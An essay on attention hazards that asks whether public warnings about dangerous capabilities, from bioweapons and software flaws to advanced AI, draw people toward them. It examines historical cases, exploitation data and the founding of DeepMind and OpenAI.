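# Attention hazards: whether warning about dangerous AI capabilities draws people toward them

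## What an attention hazard is

An attention hazard is the risk that drawing attention to a potent idea or fact increases harm, even when the idea or fact is already public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in a 2009 draft, in a typology of the ways true information can cause harm. Biosecurity researchers adopted his vocabulary, and since 2019 it has also appeared in arguments about what people should say publicly about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities.

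A case from drug design shows the difficulty. Drug companies use generative models to propose new molecules, and the scoring that steers such a model normally penalises predicted toxicity. One group of researchers changed the scoring to reward it instead. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts that in under six hours the system proposed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with a higher predicted toxicity. Nobody synthesised any of them. Companies with similar models could not guard against this misuse unless they knew about it, but publishing the result would also inform anyone who wanted a nerve agent. The researchers published and left out the operational detail. King's College London, the university of one co-author, presented the paper as a "wake-up call" to firms that use AI for drug discovery in its announcement,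 *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

### Information, data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, although that can also do harm, and it requires only a risk of harm. Convergence Analysis, a research group that wrote a guide to Bostrom's terms, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can therefore be an information hazard even if the technology turns out to be safe. The group prefers "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, so that "information hazard" isn't applied to all of biology.

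Bostrom then distinguishes hazards by what passes from one person to another, and the drug-design case contains each of the kinds that matter here. The list of molecules, or the modified code that produced it, is a data hazard, because it consists of specific details that someone could put to use. The thought that one can turn a drug generator into a poison generator by flipping the sign of its score is an idea hazard. It fits in a sentence and comes with no details, but a chemist who already has such a model may need nothing else. (Bostrom's own example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer requires.)

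An attention hazard is the risk that remains once an idea is in print. It comes from what Bostrom calls the "mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data". A newspaper feature about the paper contains no new molecules or insights, but it may reach someone who would never have opened the journal, or convince a reader who had skimmed past the result that specialists find it frightening. A single publication can carry all of these hazards at once, and a precaution against one may do nothing about another. For example, deleting the list of molecules protects the data but doesn't make the headline less striking.

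### Why it can be harmful to point at public knowledge

Bostrom argues that drawing attention to a threat can shorten an adversary's search. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary must search widely to find the one that best suits their purpose. Anyone who singles out a few potent options does part of that work for them. If defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, an adversary can infer that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. Bostrom concludes that the better defenders become at focusing on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to adversaries.

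Suppose an adversary has 100 avenues, can check one a month, and only one of them works. The search will take about 50 months on average. A credible warning that cuts the list to five, with the right one among them, reduces the average to three months. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 would work. The adversary will find one in about two months without help, so the warning saves almost no time. The argument that warnings help adversaries therefore depends on good avenues being rare and hard to recognise, and on the warner being right about which ones they are.

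*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, describes a case that fits the first supposition. A team had assembled the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from commercial DNA fragments. Anyone familiar with synthetic biology already knew this was possible, since other laboratories had built far larger genomes. But few outsiders would have connected synthetic yeast chromosomes with dangerous viruses, and the news coverage made the connection for them in detail. Esvelt regards further citation of such public material as a tragedy of the commons, in which each citation is nearly harmless but together they do harm by making the dangerous details easier to find. He left the citations out of his own paragraph on the subject. He claims only that the knowledge spread further than it would have without the coverage, and does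 not show that anyone acted on it.

Hiding an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom notes that an adversary who discovers that someone is trying to hide something may conclude that it is worth having. When an attempt to hide something makes more people look for it, this is called the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued over a photograph of her house in 2003. Jansen and Martin (2015) report in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* that the lawsuit took the photograph from six downloads to more than 420,000 within a month. They add that powerful censors usually get their way, and that the cases that backfire are memorable because they are surprising.

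The main objection to the search argument is that villains do not lack ideas. In 2006 the security writer Bruce Schneier invited readers of his blog to invent terrorist plots, and had 782 comments by the end of the month. Some people accused him of helping terrorists, and others had ideas they thought too terrifying to post. In *The Scariest Terror Threat of All*, Schneier (2006) argues that both groups wrongly assumed that attacks are easy and that terrorists only need a good idea. He writes that good ideas are "a dime a dozen" and "the hard part is execution".

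The contest is weaker evidence for the first half of that claim than for the second. Nobody tested the plots, so nobody knows how many would have worked, and 782 unsorted suggestions look rather like the haystack that Bostrom has in mind. An expert warning adds the sorting that this list lacks. The point about execution is harder to answer, because a shorter search is of little use to someone who cannot carry out what they find.

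### From notice to harm

A warning leads to harm through a person only if that person notices it, believes the capability is feasible, wants it, pursues it and succeeds. The chance of harm is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. If each chance were 50%, about 3 people in 100 would complete all five steps. The harm caused by the warning is smaller still, because some of those people would have succeeded without it. The warning's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened after it and what would have happened without it.

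Writers on AI misuse have described similar chains. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, use the term "Misuse Chain" for the steps a misuse must go through before it causes harm, and sort possible countermeasures by the step at which they act. The chain closest to the present subject is in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), which applied Bostrom's hazards to machine learning and traced a path from awareness through deployment to sustained use, with voice cloning as its example.

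In Ovadya and Whittlestone's account, awareness of a capability includes seeing a use for it. A fraudster who reads that software can imitate a voice must also see that cloning would help with the fraud, and may have to convince a superior that it works well enough to be worth the cost. A statement by a respected authority can help with that. Deployment depends on whether the gang needs a machine-learning engineer or can simply use a product, and on whether cloned voices fit into the phone scams it already runs. It also depends on conditions unrelated to AI. For example, in the United States at the time, a caller could easily fake the number on the victim's screen. Finally, the gang will keep using the method only if it finds it profitable.

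This path explains why the absence of misuse so far is poor reassurance. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, and Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this made harmful use much less likely. Photorealistic synthetic faces had been possible for more than a year when websites appeared that let anyone generate them instantly. People then needed no technical skill to make the faces, and could use them right away in the existing business of creating fake accounts. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an access ratchet, because wider access to a technology generally cannot be undone.

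Two features of Ovadya and Whittlestone's scheme matter for later use of the term. First, their definition of an attention hazard is looser than Bostrom's. It covers research that directs attention to an idea, whether or not the idea is already known, so it includes much of what Bostrom would call an idea hazard. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, published the same year (2019), keeps the two apart. It takes the idea hazard from Bostrom and adds Ovadya and Whittlestone's data and product hazards (a product hazard is software that people can use directly for harm). Second, Ovadya and Whittlestone's path to harm begins with actors who already have malicious intent, so it needs no step for motivation. For some people who hear warnings about AI, motivation is the step most open to change.

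### Who hears the warning

Lone attackers generally lack the skill to carry out the attacks they want to commit. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would raise the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill to the capability of a virologist with a doctorate. This is a forecast, but it matters for Schneier's objection, which is reassuring only while execution stays hard. If a model can help an amateur through the difficult part, knowing which part to ask about becomes more useful.

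The risk of sharing information depends on how many adversaries there are as well as how skilled they are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, reason that where the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, defenders can share easily discovered information widely, because the adversaries have it or will soon find it. Where the adversaries are many and unsophisticated, publicising even an easy insight can be risky, since a lot of them would never have had it on their own. Which case applies depends on the type of harm. Even with perfect knowledge, only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, but one person can exploit a flaw in a banking program.

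Criminal groups fall between these cases. They can hire some skilled people, and because they want money, they compare a new method with what already earns it. A warning helps them most when it includes evidence of profit, such as the amount a fraud brought in.

A state with its own weapons scientists has the means to pursue a dangerous capability, and will often have noticed it before anyone warns about it. A foreign warning can still change the state's view of how seriously its rivals take the capability, and so how much it wants to avoid falling behind. Lewis and colleagues cite Japan's biological weapons programme before the Second World War as an example.

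Investors and founders can cause harm without any ill will. A person who hears that a technology could overturn the balance of power may see a business opportunity, or a reason to build it first and more carefully than others would. The harm, if it comes, lies in faster progress or fiercer competition rather than in their success itself. Bostrom classes this separately as a development hazard, in which advances in a field lead to bad consequences without any particular enemy. A model based on terrorists fits this audience poorly because warnings influence investors and founders mainly by making the technology desirable.

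Rival laboratories already want the capability and employ people who can build it. They follow each other's announcements closely, so they will almost certainly notice a warning. But they may not know which lines of work succeed. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to try to replicate it and to succeed. A laboratory that announces "our model can do this, and it worries us" has shown its competitors where to direct their computing time.

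### Public concern as protection

Defenders are also an audience for warnings. Before it acts, a telephone company must notice the problem, believe in it and care enough to pay for a remedy. Ovadya and Whittlestone saw that the need to persuade defenders conflicts with caution. To limit attention hazards, they suggested being very careful about describing malicious uses to media organisations and others with a large reach. In the same passage, they conceded that wider concern might be what leads technology platforms to prioritise tools that detect cloned voices, or telecoms companies to build systems against faked numbers.

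They did not say which consideration matters more, and gave no example of a fraudster who learned the trick from the press. They reported that criminals were already using synthetic voices for financial crime in 2019. At least some fraudsters could therefore learn nothing new from another article on voice cloning, while many of the people able to fix the telephone network had yet to act. An article about a capability that no criminal has used would help attackers more, but it would also give defenders more time before the access ratchet turns.

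The danger of publishing information depends less on how many readers are defenders or attackers than on what each reader can do with it. In 2007, Schneier quoted a New York Times blogger who had asked readers for terrorist plots and presumed that far more people who fight terror read the blog than terrorists do. Defenders probably do outnumber attackers among the readers of most publications, but a thousand sympathetic readers who cannot repair anything do not offset one who can exploit the information.

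These hazards do not make silence the default. Bostrom expressly declined to estimate how common or serious information hazards are, and wrote that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because the benefits of information may be so much larger. More recent advice on AI tries to separate what to share from what to withhold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that a company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse from a new system may find it in its own interest to inform others so that they can reduce the risk, but that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of the system could be too sensitive to share. Withholding those methods deals well with the data hazard, but everyone on the list above can still read the announcement that there is something to find.

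## How to test whether a warning drew someone in

Showing that a person heard a warning and later did what it described does not show that the warning was the cause. Three questions get most of the way:

1. Did the actor meet the warning before acting?
2. Did the actor lack the idea, or the interest, until then?
3. Would another source soon have supplied it?

The warning drew the actor in if the answers are yes, yes and no. With any other answers, it played a smaller part. If the actor had already started, the warning can't have caused that, but it may have encouraged them to continue. If they already knew about the idea and wanted to pursue it, they may still have learned from the warning that it was more promising than the alternatives. And if the idea was about to reach them by another route, the warning only brought the project forward. Suppose a gang reads an article about voice cloning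 in March, but would have seen an advertisement for the software in June anyway. The article's counterfactual effect is then about three months of fraud.

The later questions on the list are harder to answer. Dates can usually settle whether the warning came before the act. Finding out what someone knew or wanted beforehand takes private records, and what would have happened without the warning is always an estimate. This applies equally to founders who read warnings about AI and to criminals who copy a published example of misuse, but the historical cases with the most at stake concern biological weapons.

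### The al-Qaeda memo

On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of its Military Committee, about a book he had been reading on biological weapons. He came close to defining an attention hazard in saying that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make.

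The message's provenance is good but imperfect. Pita and Gunaratna, in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, recount that Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two computers in Kabul after the American-led invasion of 2001. The seller said they had been stolen from Atif's office. Letters to al-Zawahiri from a microbiologist, found separately at a laboratory near Kandahar and a nearby training camp, support the view that al-Zawahiri directed a programme. The message was private, so it was probably not propaganda. But al-Zawahiri was recommending a project to a colleague, and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument for pursuing it, so he may have simplified his account of where the idea came from.

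The order of events is consistent with a warning having prompted the programme. Pita and Gunaratna date its start to May 1999, a month after the message, in which al-Zawahiri referred to earlier statements without saying who made them. One candidate is William Cohen, then the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997 he held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that much anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Someone allegedly found a photograph of the scene in Afghanistan. If Cohen's broadcast was the warning, it came about 18 months before the programme began.

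It is much less clear that al-Qaeda lacked the interest. Harmouch (2026) attributes its weapons work to a longstanding ambition, and writes that its leaders regarded acquiring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an obligation. Osama bin Laden declared this a religious duty in 1998, after Cohen's broadcast, so his declaration doesn't prove that the ambition came first. The structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s already included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, which is better evidence. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center says al-Qaeda escalated its chemical and biological work after it moved to Afghanistan in 1996, which suggests that the work had already begun.

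These accounts can be reconciled with the memo, because an organisation can want weapons of mass destruction in general without having paid much attention to a particular kind. Al-Zawahiri's remark would then mean that the warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to that kind, as Bostrom's search argument predicts, but did not create its desire for weapons of mass destruction.

Al-Qaeda also had other sources for the idea. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced its interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack would have been known around the world even if American officials had never mentioned germs, and by 1999 al-Zawahiri was working through Western books and journals on his own initiative. Al-Qaeda would probably have turned to biological weapons within a few years anyway.

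Aum, though, had money and technical means and still failed with anthrax, because it had only a harmless vaccine strain and could not spread even that properly. Anyone who studied its record would have concluded that such weapons were hard to make, whereas al-Zawahiri concluded from his enemies' warnings that they were easy. To the extent that this belief was wrong, it falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information. It could still have drawn al-Qaeda into a project it was badly placed to finish.

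The programme did not get far. Its budget was between $2,000 and $4,000. Abdur Rauf Ahmed, the Pakistani microbiologist who wrote the letters, travelled in Europe without obtaining a dangerous strain and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the work was further ahead than intelligence agencies had estimated, but the programme led to no known attack. The memo is fairly good evidence that warnings can steer a group that is already searching, but poor evidence that they create the intention. It provides almost no evidence about harm, since the group failed at the later steps.

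### Ishii and the Geneva Protocol

Japan's biological weapons programme undoubtedly caused harm, but the evidence linking it to a warning is weak. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Shiro Ishii was the army officer behind Unit 731, which developed biological weapons and experimented on prisoners. According to *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, "it is said that" the signing of the Protocol first convinced him that Japan needed such weapons.

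The story is plausible. Governments do not usually negotiate a ban on a weapon they think useless, so an outsider could infer from a treaty that serious people think the weapon has value. But the phrase "it is said" suggests hearsay. The story would also have suited Ishii, who had to persuade his superiors to pay for a laboratory and could present the treaty as proof that foreign powers took the subject seriously.

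If Ishii did notice the Protocol when countries signed it, the order of events fits the idea that it drew him in, but the gap is long. He spent two years studying American and European research facilities before setting up his first laboratory, and the imperial decrees authorising two biological warfare units date from 1936. The Protocol may have aroused the interest that led him to make the tour, or he may equally have become interested during it. Deciding between these explanations would require letters or notes from before 1925 that show what he then thought about germ weapons, and a later anecdote can't replace them.

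The Protocol was certainly not the only place to come across the idea. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), a history of the negotiations, describes League of Nations work on future chemical and bacteriological threats, which ended with a report in 1924. An army doctor who followed international affairs could have learned from that report that governments were worried, a year before the Protocol was signed. Johnson (2021) adds that the pursuit of biological weapons began well before Unit 731 was established. Japan also had capable microbiologists. Lewis and colleagues use Japan as an example of how foreign concern can influence a state. They may be right about Ishii personally, but one officer's enthusiasm does not explain why an army and a government supported him for years.

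Their budget and staff were large. Harris, in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era*, puts annual spending on biological warfare research with human subjects at about $90 million in 1998 dollars. At Japan's surrender, more than 400 officers and civilian experts were stationed at the main site, Ping Fan, and its satellites. Johnson counts thousands of people killed after experiments between 1936 and 1945. Harris, who includes the wider crimes of Japan's medical researchers, estimates several hundred thousand deaths.

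With harm on that scale, even a small chance that the Protocol brought the programme forward by a year deserves some weight. The Protocol may also have discouraged other governments from starting programmes, and that possibility deserves weight too, although programmes that were never started are even harder to document than Ishii's thinking in 1925.

### Attacks after the disclosure of software flaws

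A few cases cannot show how often warnings draw people in. Data from software security can come closer, because researchers disclose thousands of flaws on known dates and security companies log the attacks that follow.

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used data from the antivirus company Symantec to compare attacks before and after disclosure. They took known flaws in Windows and Windows programs and identified the malicious files that Symantec's antivirus products linked to each flaw. They then looked for those files in a log of the executable files (programs, but not documents such as PDFs) that 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008. If a file appeared in the log before its flaw became public, somebody had been exploiting the flaw in secret, which is known as a zero-day attack.

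Bilge and Dumitras found 18 such flaws. The secret attacks had lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the flaws they had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw. The number of different malicious files exploiting a flaw rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras thought this second increase happened mostly because criminals reused proven attacks in other malware.

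This case does fairly well on the three questions. The rise came after the disclosure. Most of the new attacks probably came from people who had not been using the flaw, since there had been so few attacks before. And because the original attackers had kept the flaw secret for most of a year, there is little reason to think everyone else would have learned of it from another source that same week.

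The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, and antivirus companies update their software to recognise an attack once they know about it. This change in measurement could easily produce a doubling, but it could not plausibly produce a 100,000-fold increase on its own. They also counted attacks without establishing how many succeeded. Somebody had already found all 18 flaws worth exploiting, so the typical flaw may attract much less interest.

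The larger difficulty is that the disclosures gave away technical details as well as drawing attention. A public advisory typically identifies the faulty component and the kind of mistake in it. The software company's repair then shows which code changed, and attackers can sometimes use that to work out an attack. Four of the 18 flaws have a recorded date for the publication of a working exploit, and each date is within a day of the disclosure. In Bostrom's terms, the disclosures created a data hazard and an attention hazard at the same time. The increase is therefore better read as an upper limit on what a warning alone might do. An announcement that "Windows contains a serious flaw" would draw attention while revealing almost nothing, and this study does not show how many attackers would respond to it.

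### How many disclosed flaws attract attackers

Recent figures, which start from all published flaws, are very different. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026), an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, found 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4% of the number of flaws published in the same six months, down from 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

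This figure compares two different groups, so it is not the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit, though people often quote it that way. Many of the 495 had been public for months or years, and many of the newly published flaws will first be attacked later. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, does not divide one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the number published without any change in what attackers do. Part of the fall from 1.9% may therefore come from changes in record-keeping.

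Garrity also gives a count that avoids most of this problem. About 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 were exploited within 31 days. His 1.4% figure implies that roughly 35,000 flaws were published in that period, so a little over half a percent were known to be exploited within a month. That share is a minimum, because nobody detects every attack.

The trend in early exploitation is more informative than the level. The 200 early exploitations are close to his figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, even though the number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months alone. If every disclosure drew its own attackers, early exploitation should have grown too. Attackers seem able to handle only so many flaws at a time, and to pick the best ones. If so, an extra disclosure mostly competes with others for their attention. This may not last, because the number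 of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, and AI could increase the number that attackers can handle.

For a sizeable minority of exploited flaws, disclosure cannot have attracted the first attacker, who acted before seeing the warning. Garrity found that 23% of the flaws exploited in the first half of 2026 were exploited on or before the day of publication. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported a share of 29% for 2025, out of 884 newly exploited flaws. Other attackers may still have joined in after disclosure, as they did with the 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitras studied.

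Figures on speed are easy to misread in the same way. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. The 71% covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so it does not mean that a newly disclosed flaw has a 71% chance of being attacked within a week. Firms also report different speeds for exploited flaws. Garrity put the median time from publication to being listed as exploited at 80 days. Companies see different attacks and count from different starting dates, which probably explains much of the gap.

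Project Glasswing offers a small test of whether publicity draws attackers to particular software flaws. Anthropic announced the project, its effort to find such flaws with AI, in April 2026 and warned that the same ability could help attackers hijack systems. By the time of Garrity's analysis, 126 flaws found by the project had been published and attackers had exploited one of them, compared with about two expected from the general ratio. Of all 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. The numbers are small and the period is short, but so far there is no sign that the publicity made the Glasswing flaws more attractive to attackers. These counts do not show whether it encouraged attackers to search for flaws with AI themselves.

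A case from November 2026 comes closer to showing the effect of attention, and also shows why that effect is so hard to isolate. More than 100 flaws in OpenEMR, free software for keeping medical records, became public that month, many of them on 8 November. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes how VulnCheck then put deliberately vulnerable copies online to see who would attack them. The first attacks came on 9 November, and by 27 November there had been 1,053, from only 12 internet addresses. The attackers used six of the new flaws and two that had been public since earlier in the year.

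The November disclosures contained no new details about the two older flaws, so if attacks on those flaws increased, the likely reason is that the news made OpenEMR as a whole look like a good target. That would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's strict sense. But VulnCheck set up its test systems only after the disclosures, so there is no earlier count to compare with, and attackers may have been using the older flaws at the same rate since the spring.

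### Imitation after media reports

Suicide is the best-measured case of people copying something after hearing about it. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that compared suicide rates before and after media coverage of a death. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* reports the result that, across 31 studies with data from four continents between 1947 and 2016, the risk of suicide rose by 13% after extensive reporting. When the reports mentioned the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%.

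This evidence is stronger than anything available for weapons because the populations are large, the outcome is on public record, and researchers have repeated the comparison in many places. It also separates the effect of attention from that of technical detail better than the software studies do, since most readers already know that suicide exists and learn nothing new about how to do it. The larger increase for the reported method resembles what al-Zawahiri described, in that drawing attention to one option can influence which one people choose.

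However, coverage does not always have the same effect. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect* reviews research on both harmful and protective effects. There are also several reasons to doubt that the 13% figure applies to projects that need skill.

One difference between suicide reports and weapons warnings is the mechanism by which they might draw people in. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* lists two mechanisms for imitation: identification with the person who died, especially someone the reader revered, and the impression that suicide is an accepted response to adversity. A defence minister's warning about anthrax gives readers nobody to identify with and presents the act as monstrous. A news story about a successful attacker might be more like a suicide report.

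Another is how much time and work separate the impulse from the act. Media reports reach people who are already in crisis, and a crisis can pass. Al-Qaeda's programme needed recruits, a laboratory and years of work, and it stalled for lack of them. Interest prompted by a news story would have to last through all of that. People drawn in by a warning are also likely to be less committed and less skilled than those who would have started without it, so a 13% increase in people who become interested should mean a smaller increase in people who succeed.

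Even if the 13% did carry over in full, nobody could detect it. If terrorist groups started a serious biological weapons programme once every ten years, a 13% increase would add one more about every 77 years. Researchers can detect an effect of this size in suicide only because so many people die by suicide. For rare and catastrophic acts, the historical record is equally consistent with no effect and with one that would matter a great deal.

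### Warnings that left no record

All of this evidence is subject to selection bias. Historians know about al-Zawahiri's remark because al-Qaeda started a programme, the United States invaded Afghanistan and a reporter happened to buy the computer that held it. The WMD Commission, the US panel that reviewed the intelligence, described the documents and interviews on al-Qaeda's weapons work as a byproduct of the military campaign. If al-Zawahiri had ignored the warnings, he would have had no reason to write about them.

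Suppose officials in various countries gave 200 public warnings about biological weapons in the 1990s, and one of them influenced one group. If researchers start from known programmes and look for a warning behind each, they will find one every time. If they start from the warnings instead, they will find that 199 of the 200 led to nothing. Both findings are correct, but only the second helps an official estimate what is likely to happen after the next warning.

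The missing records also include secret programmes that nobody discovered and attacks that failed because a warning had led somebody to prepare for them. A missing record therefore does not necessarily mean that a warning had no effect.

Researchers on suicide have faced the same problem and partly solved it. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, on South Korea, notes that earlier studies examined single cases or cases the researchers had picked themselves, and may have left out deaths that seemed to have little effect. The study instead chose its cases systematically and tested them in one statistical model. Researchers on weapons could similarly list warnings, such as every statement on germ weapons by a defence minister over 20 years, before looking at what followed. Software security already has such a list, because a published flaw gets a number whether or not anyone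 ever attacks it.

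## Whether warnings about AI brought founders and money into the field

People who feared advanced AI helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that have done most to build it. The strong version of the claim that warnings backfired is that, without the writing on AI risk, these companies would not exist or would have appeared years later. The weak version is that the writing influenced only who founded them and why.

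People who disagree about most other things support something close to the strong form of the claim. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Eliezer Yudkowsky with accelerating AI. Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher who has argued for some 20 years that advanced AI would end life on Earth. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, quotes Altman as calling Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and reports his suggestion that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

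Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who run the online forum LessWrong, similarly wrote that the rationalist community (which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing), effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and ideas about AI alignment had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding the three companies. They would have felt better about a world without the companies, though they were quite uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted them in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, but he congratulated the movements on their influence. He argued that nobody would take a real interest in AI safety without progress in AI.

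These statements are weaker evidence than they look. Altman knows why he started OpenAI, but he was talking about a man who wants the company shut down, and crediting such a critic with its existence is an effective taunt. Habryka and Pace were judging the influence of their own circle, which people tend to overrate. They also made the separate claim that the circle had a large effect on how soon advanced AI would arrive. A warning can lead to a company's founding without changing the pace of AI much, if the company's staff would otherwise have done similar work at Google.

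### DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do. That summer Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI that Yudkowsky's institute ran with backing from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the three foundings based on more than 80 interviews. Hassabis had prepared for the meeting for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel's firm invested £1.4 million, becoming DeepMind's first major investor.

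Only the first of the three questions that test whether a warning drew someone in is easy to answer here. The founders knew the warnings well before they started. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence in 2007, according to Astral Codex Ten, psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog.

It is hard to say whether the founders would have been interested in AGI without the warnings, because in those years the same people often promoted the technology and warned about it. Yudkowsky had started out wanting to build AGI, and he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 to work on a "friendly" version. A young scientist who joined this group would have heard that AGI was possible and enormously important as well as dangerous. By 2010, the DeepMind founders had settled on their plan and were looking for funding.

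Another investor might have backed DeepMind, but perhaps not soon, since few people were interested in AI at the time. By the end of 2012 large companies were bidding tens of millions of dollars for AI researchers, and DeepMind could probably have found backers then. If so, Yudkowsky brought the company forward by about two years. He did this by introducing Hassabis to Thiel, however, rather than by warning about AI, and he could have published the same arguments without making the introduction.

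Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind is a much clearer case of a warning attracting money. About two years after the meeting with Thiel, Hassabis had lunch with Musk at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk was speechless because he had not thought of that danger, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology.

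Musk heard the warning before he invested in DeepMind, and it gave him a worry he did not already have. He would probably have come across that worry elsewhere by 2014, when it reached the bestseller lists. The anecdote may have been embellished in retelling. DeepMind already existed, so the warning only brought money to an existing company. Its larger effect may have been to give Musk a stake in DeepMind, which he lost when Google bought the company.

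### OpenAI

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any previous technology, even nuclear weapons, and it became a New York Times bestseller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million to study the danger, according to *Superintelligence FAQ*. Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the subject.

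Later that year Altman proposed building general AI himself. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces his emails with Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against him. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that since somebody would build it anyway, he would like "someone other than Google" to build it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In June he proposed that the mission be to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed.

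The emails show how a warning about a technology can lead someone to build it. Altman accepted that the technology was powerful and dangerous, but he thought nobody could prevent it, so he concluded that the safest course was to build it before a competitor he trusted less. A reader who thought it could be prevented might have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same book. Altman had also been planning a public letter on regulation, but he now suggested holding it back until the laboratory was under way.

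Musk's emails suggest that he was troubled by Google's control of DeepMind in particular. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. In a message listed by Tech Emails, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, later told him that the other founders shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Metz and colleagues give much weight to a quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, when Larry Page, then the head of Google, accused him of favouring humans over machines. Musk later called this "the last straw", but Altman had already proposed the laboratory in May, so the quarrel can't have been the origin of the idea.

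Both men had therefore encountered the warnings before they acted, but either may already have been interested in AI before encountering them. Altman had studied in Stanford's AI laboratory. Fortune (2025) reports that he tried to persuade Sutskever in 2014 to help build AGI, and that he recalled telling people that year that he wanted to start such an effort. Bostrom's book came out in the middle of that year, and these accounts don't establish whether Altman's plans came before or after it. Yudkowsky's writing was much older and could have reached Altman at any time, as Altman's 2023 remark implies. However, Altman's proposal to Musk mentions Google but not Yudkowsky.

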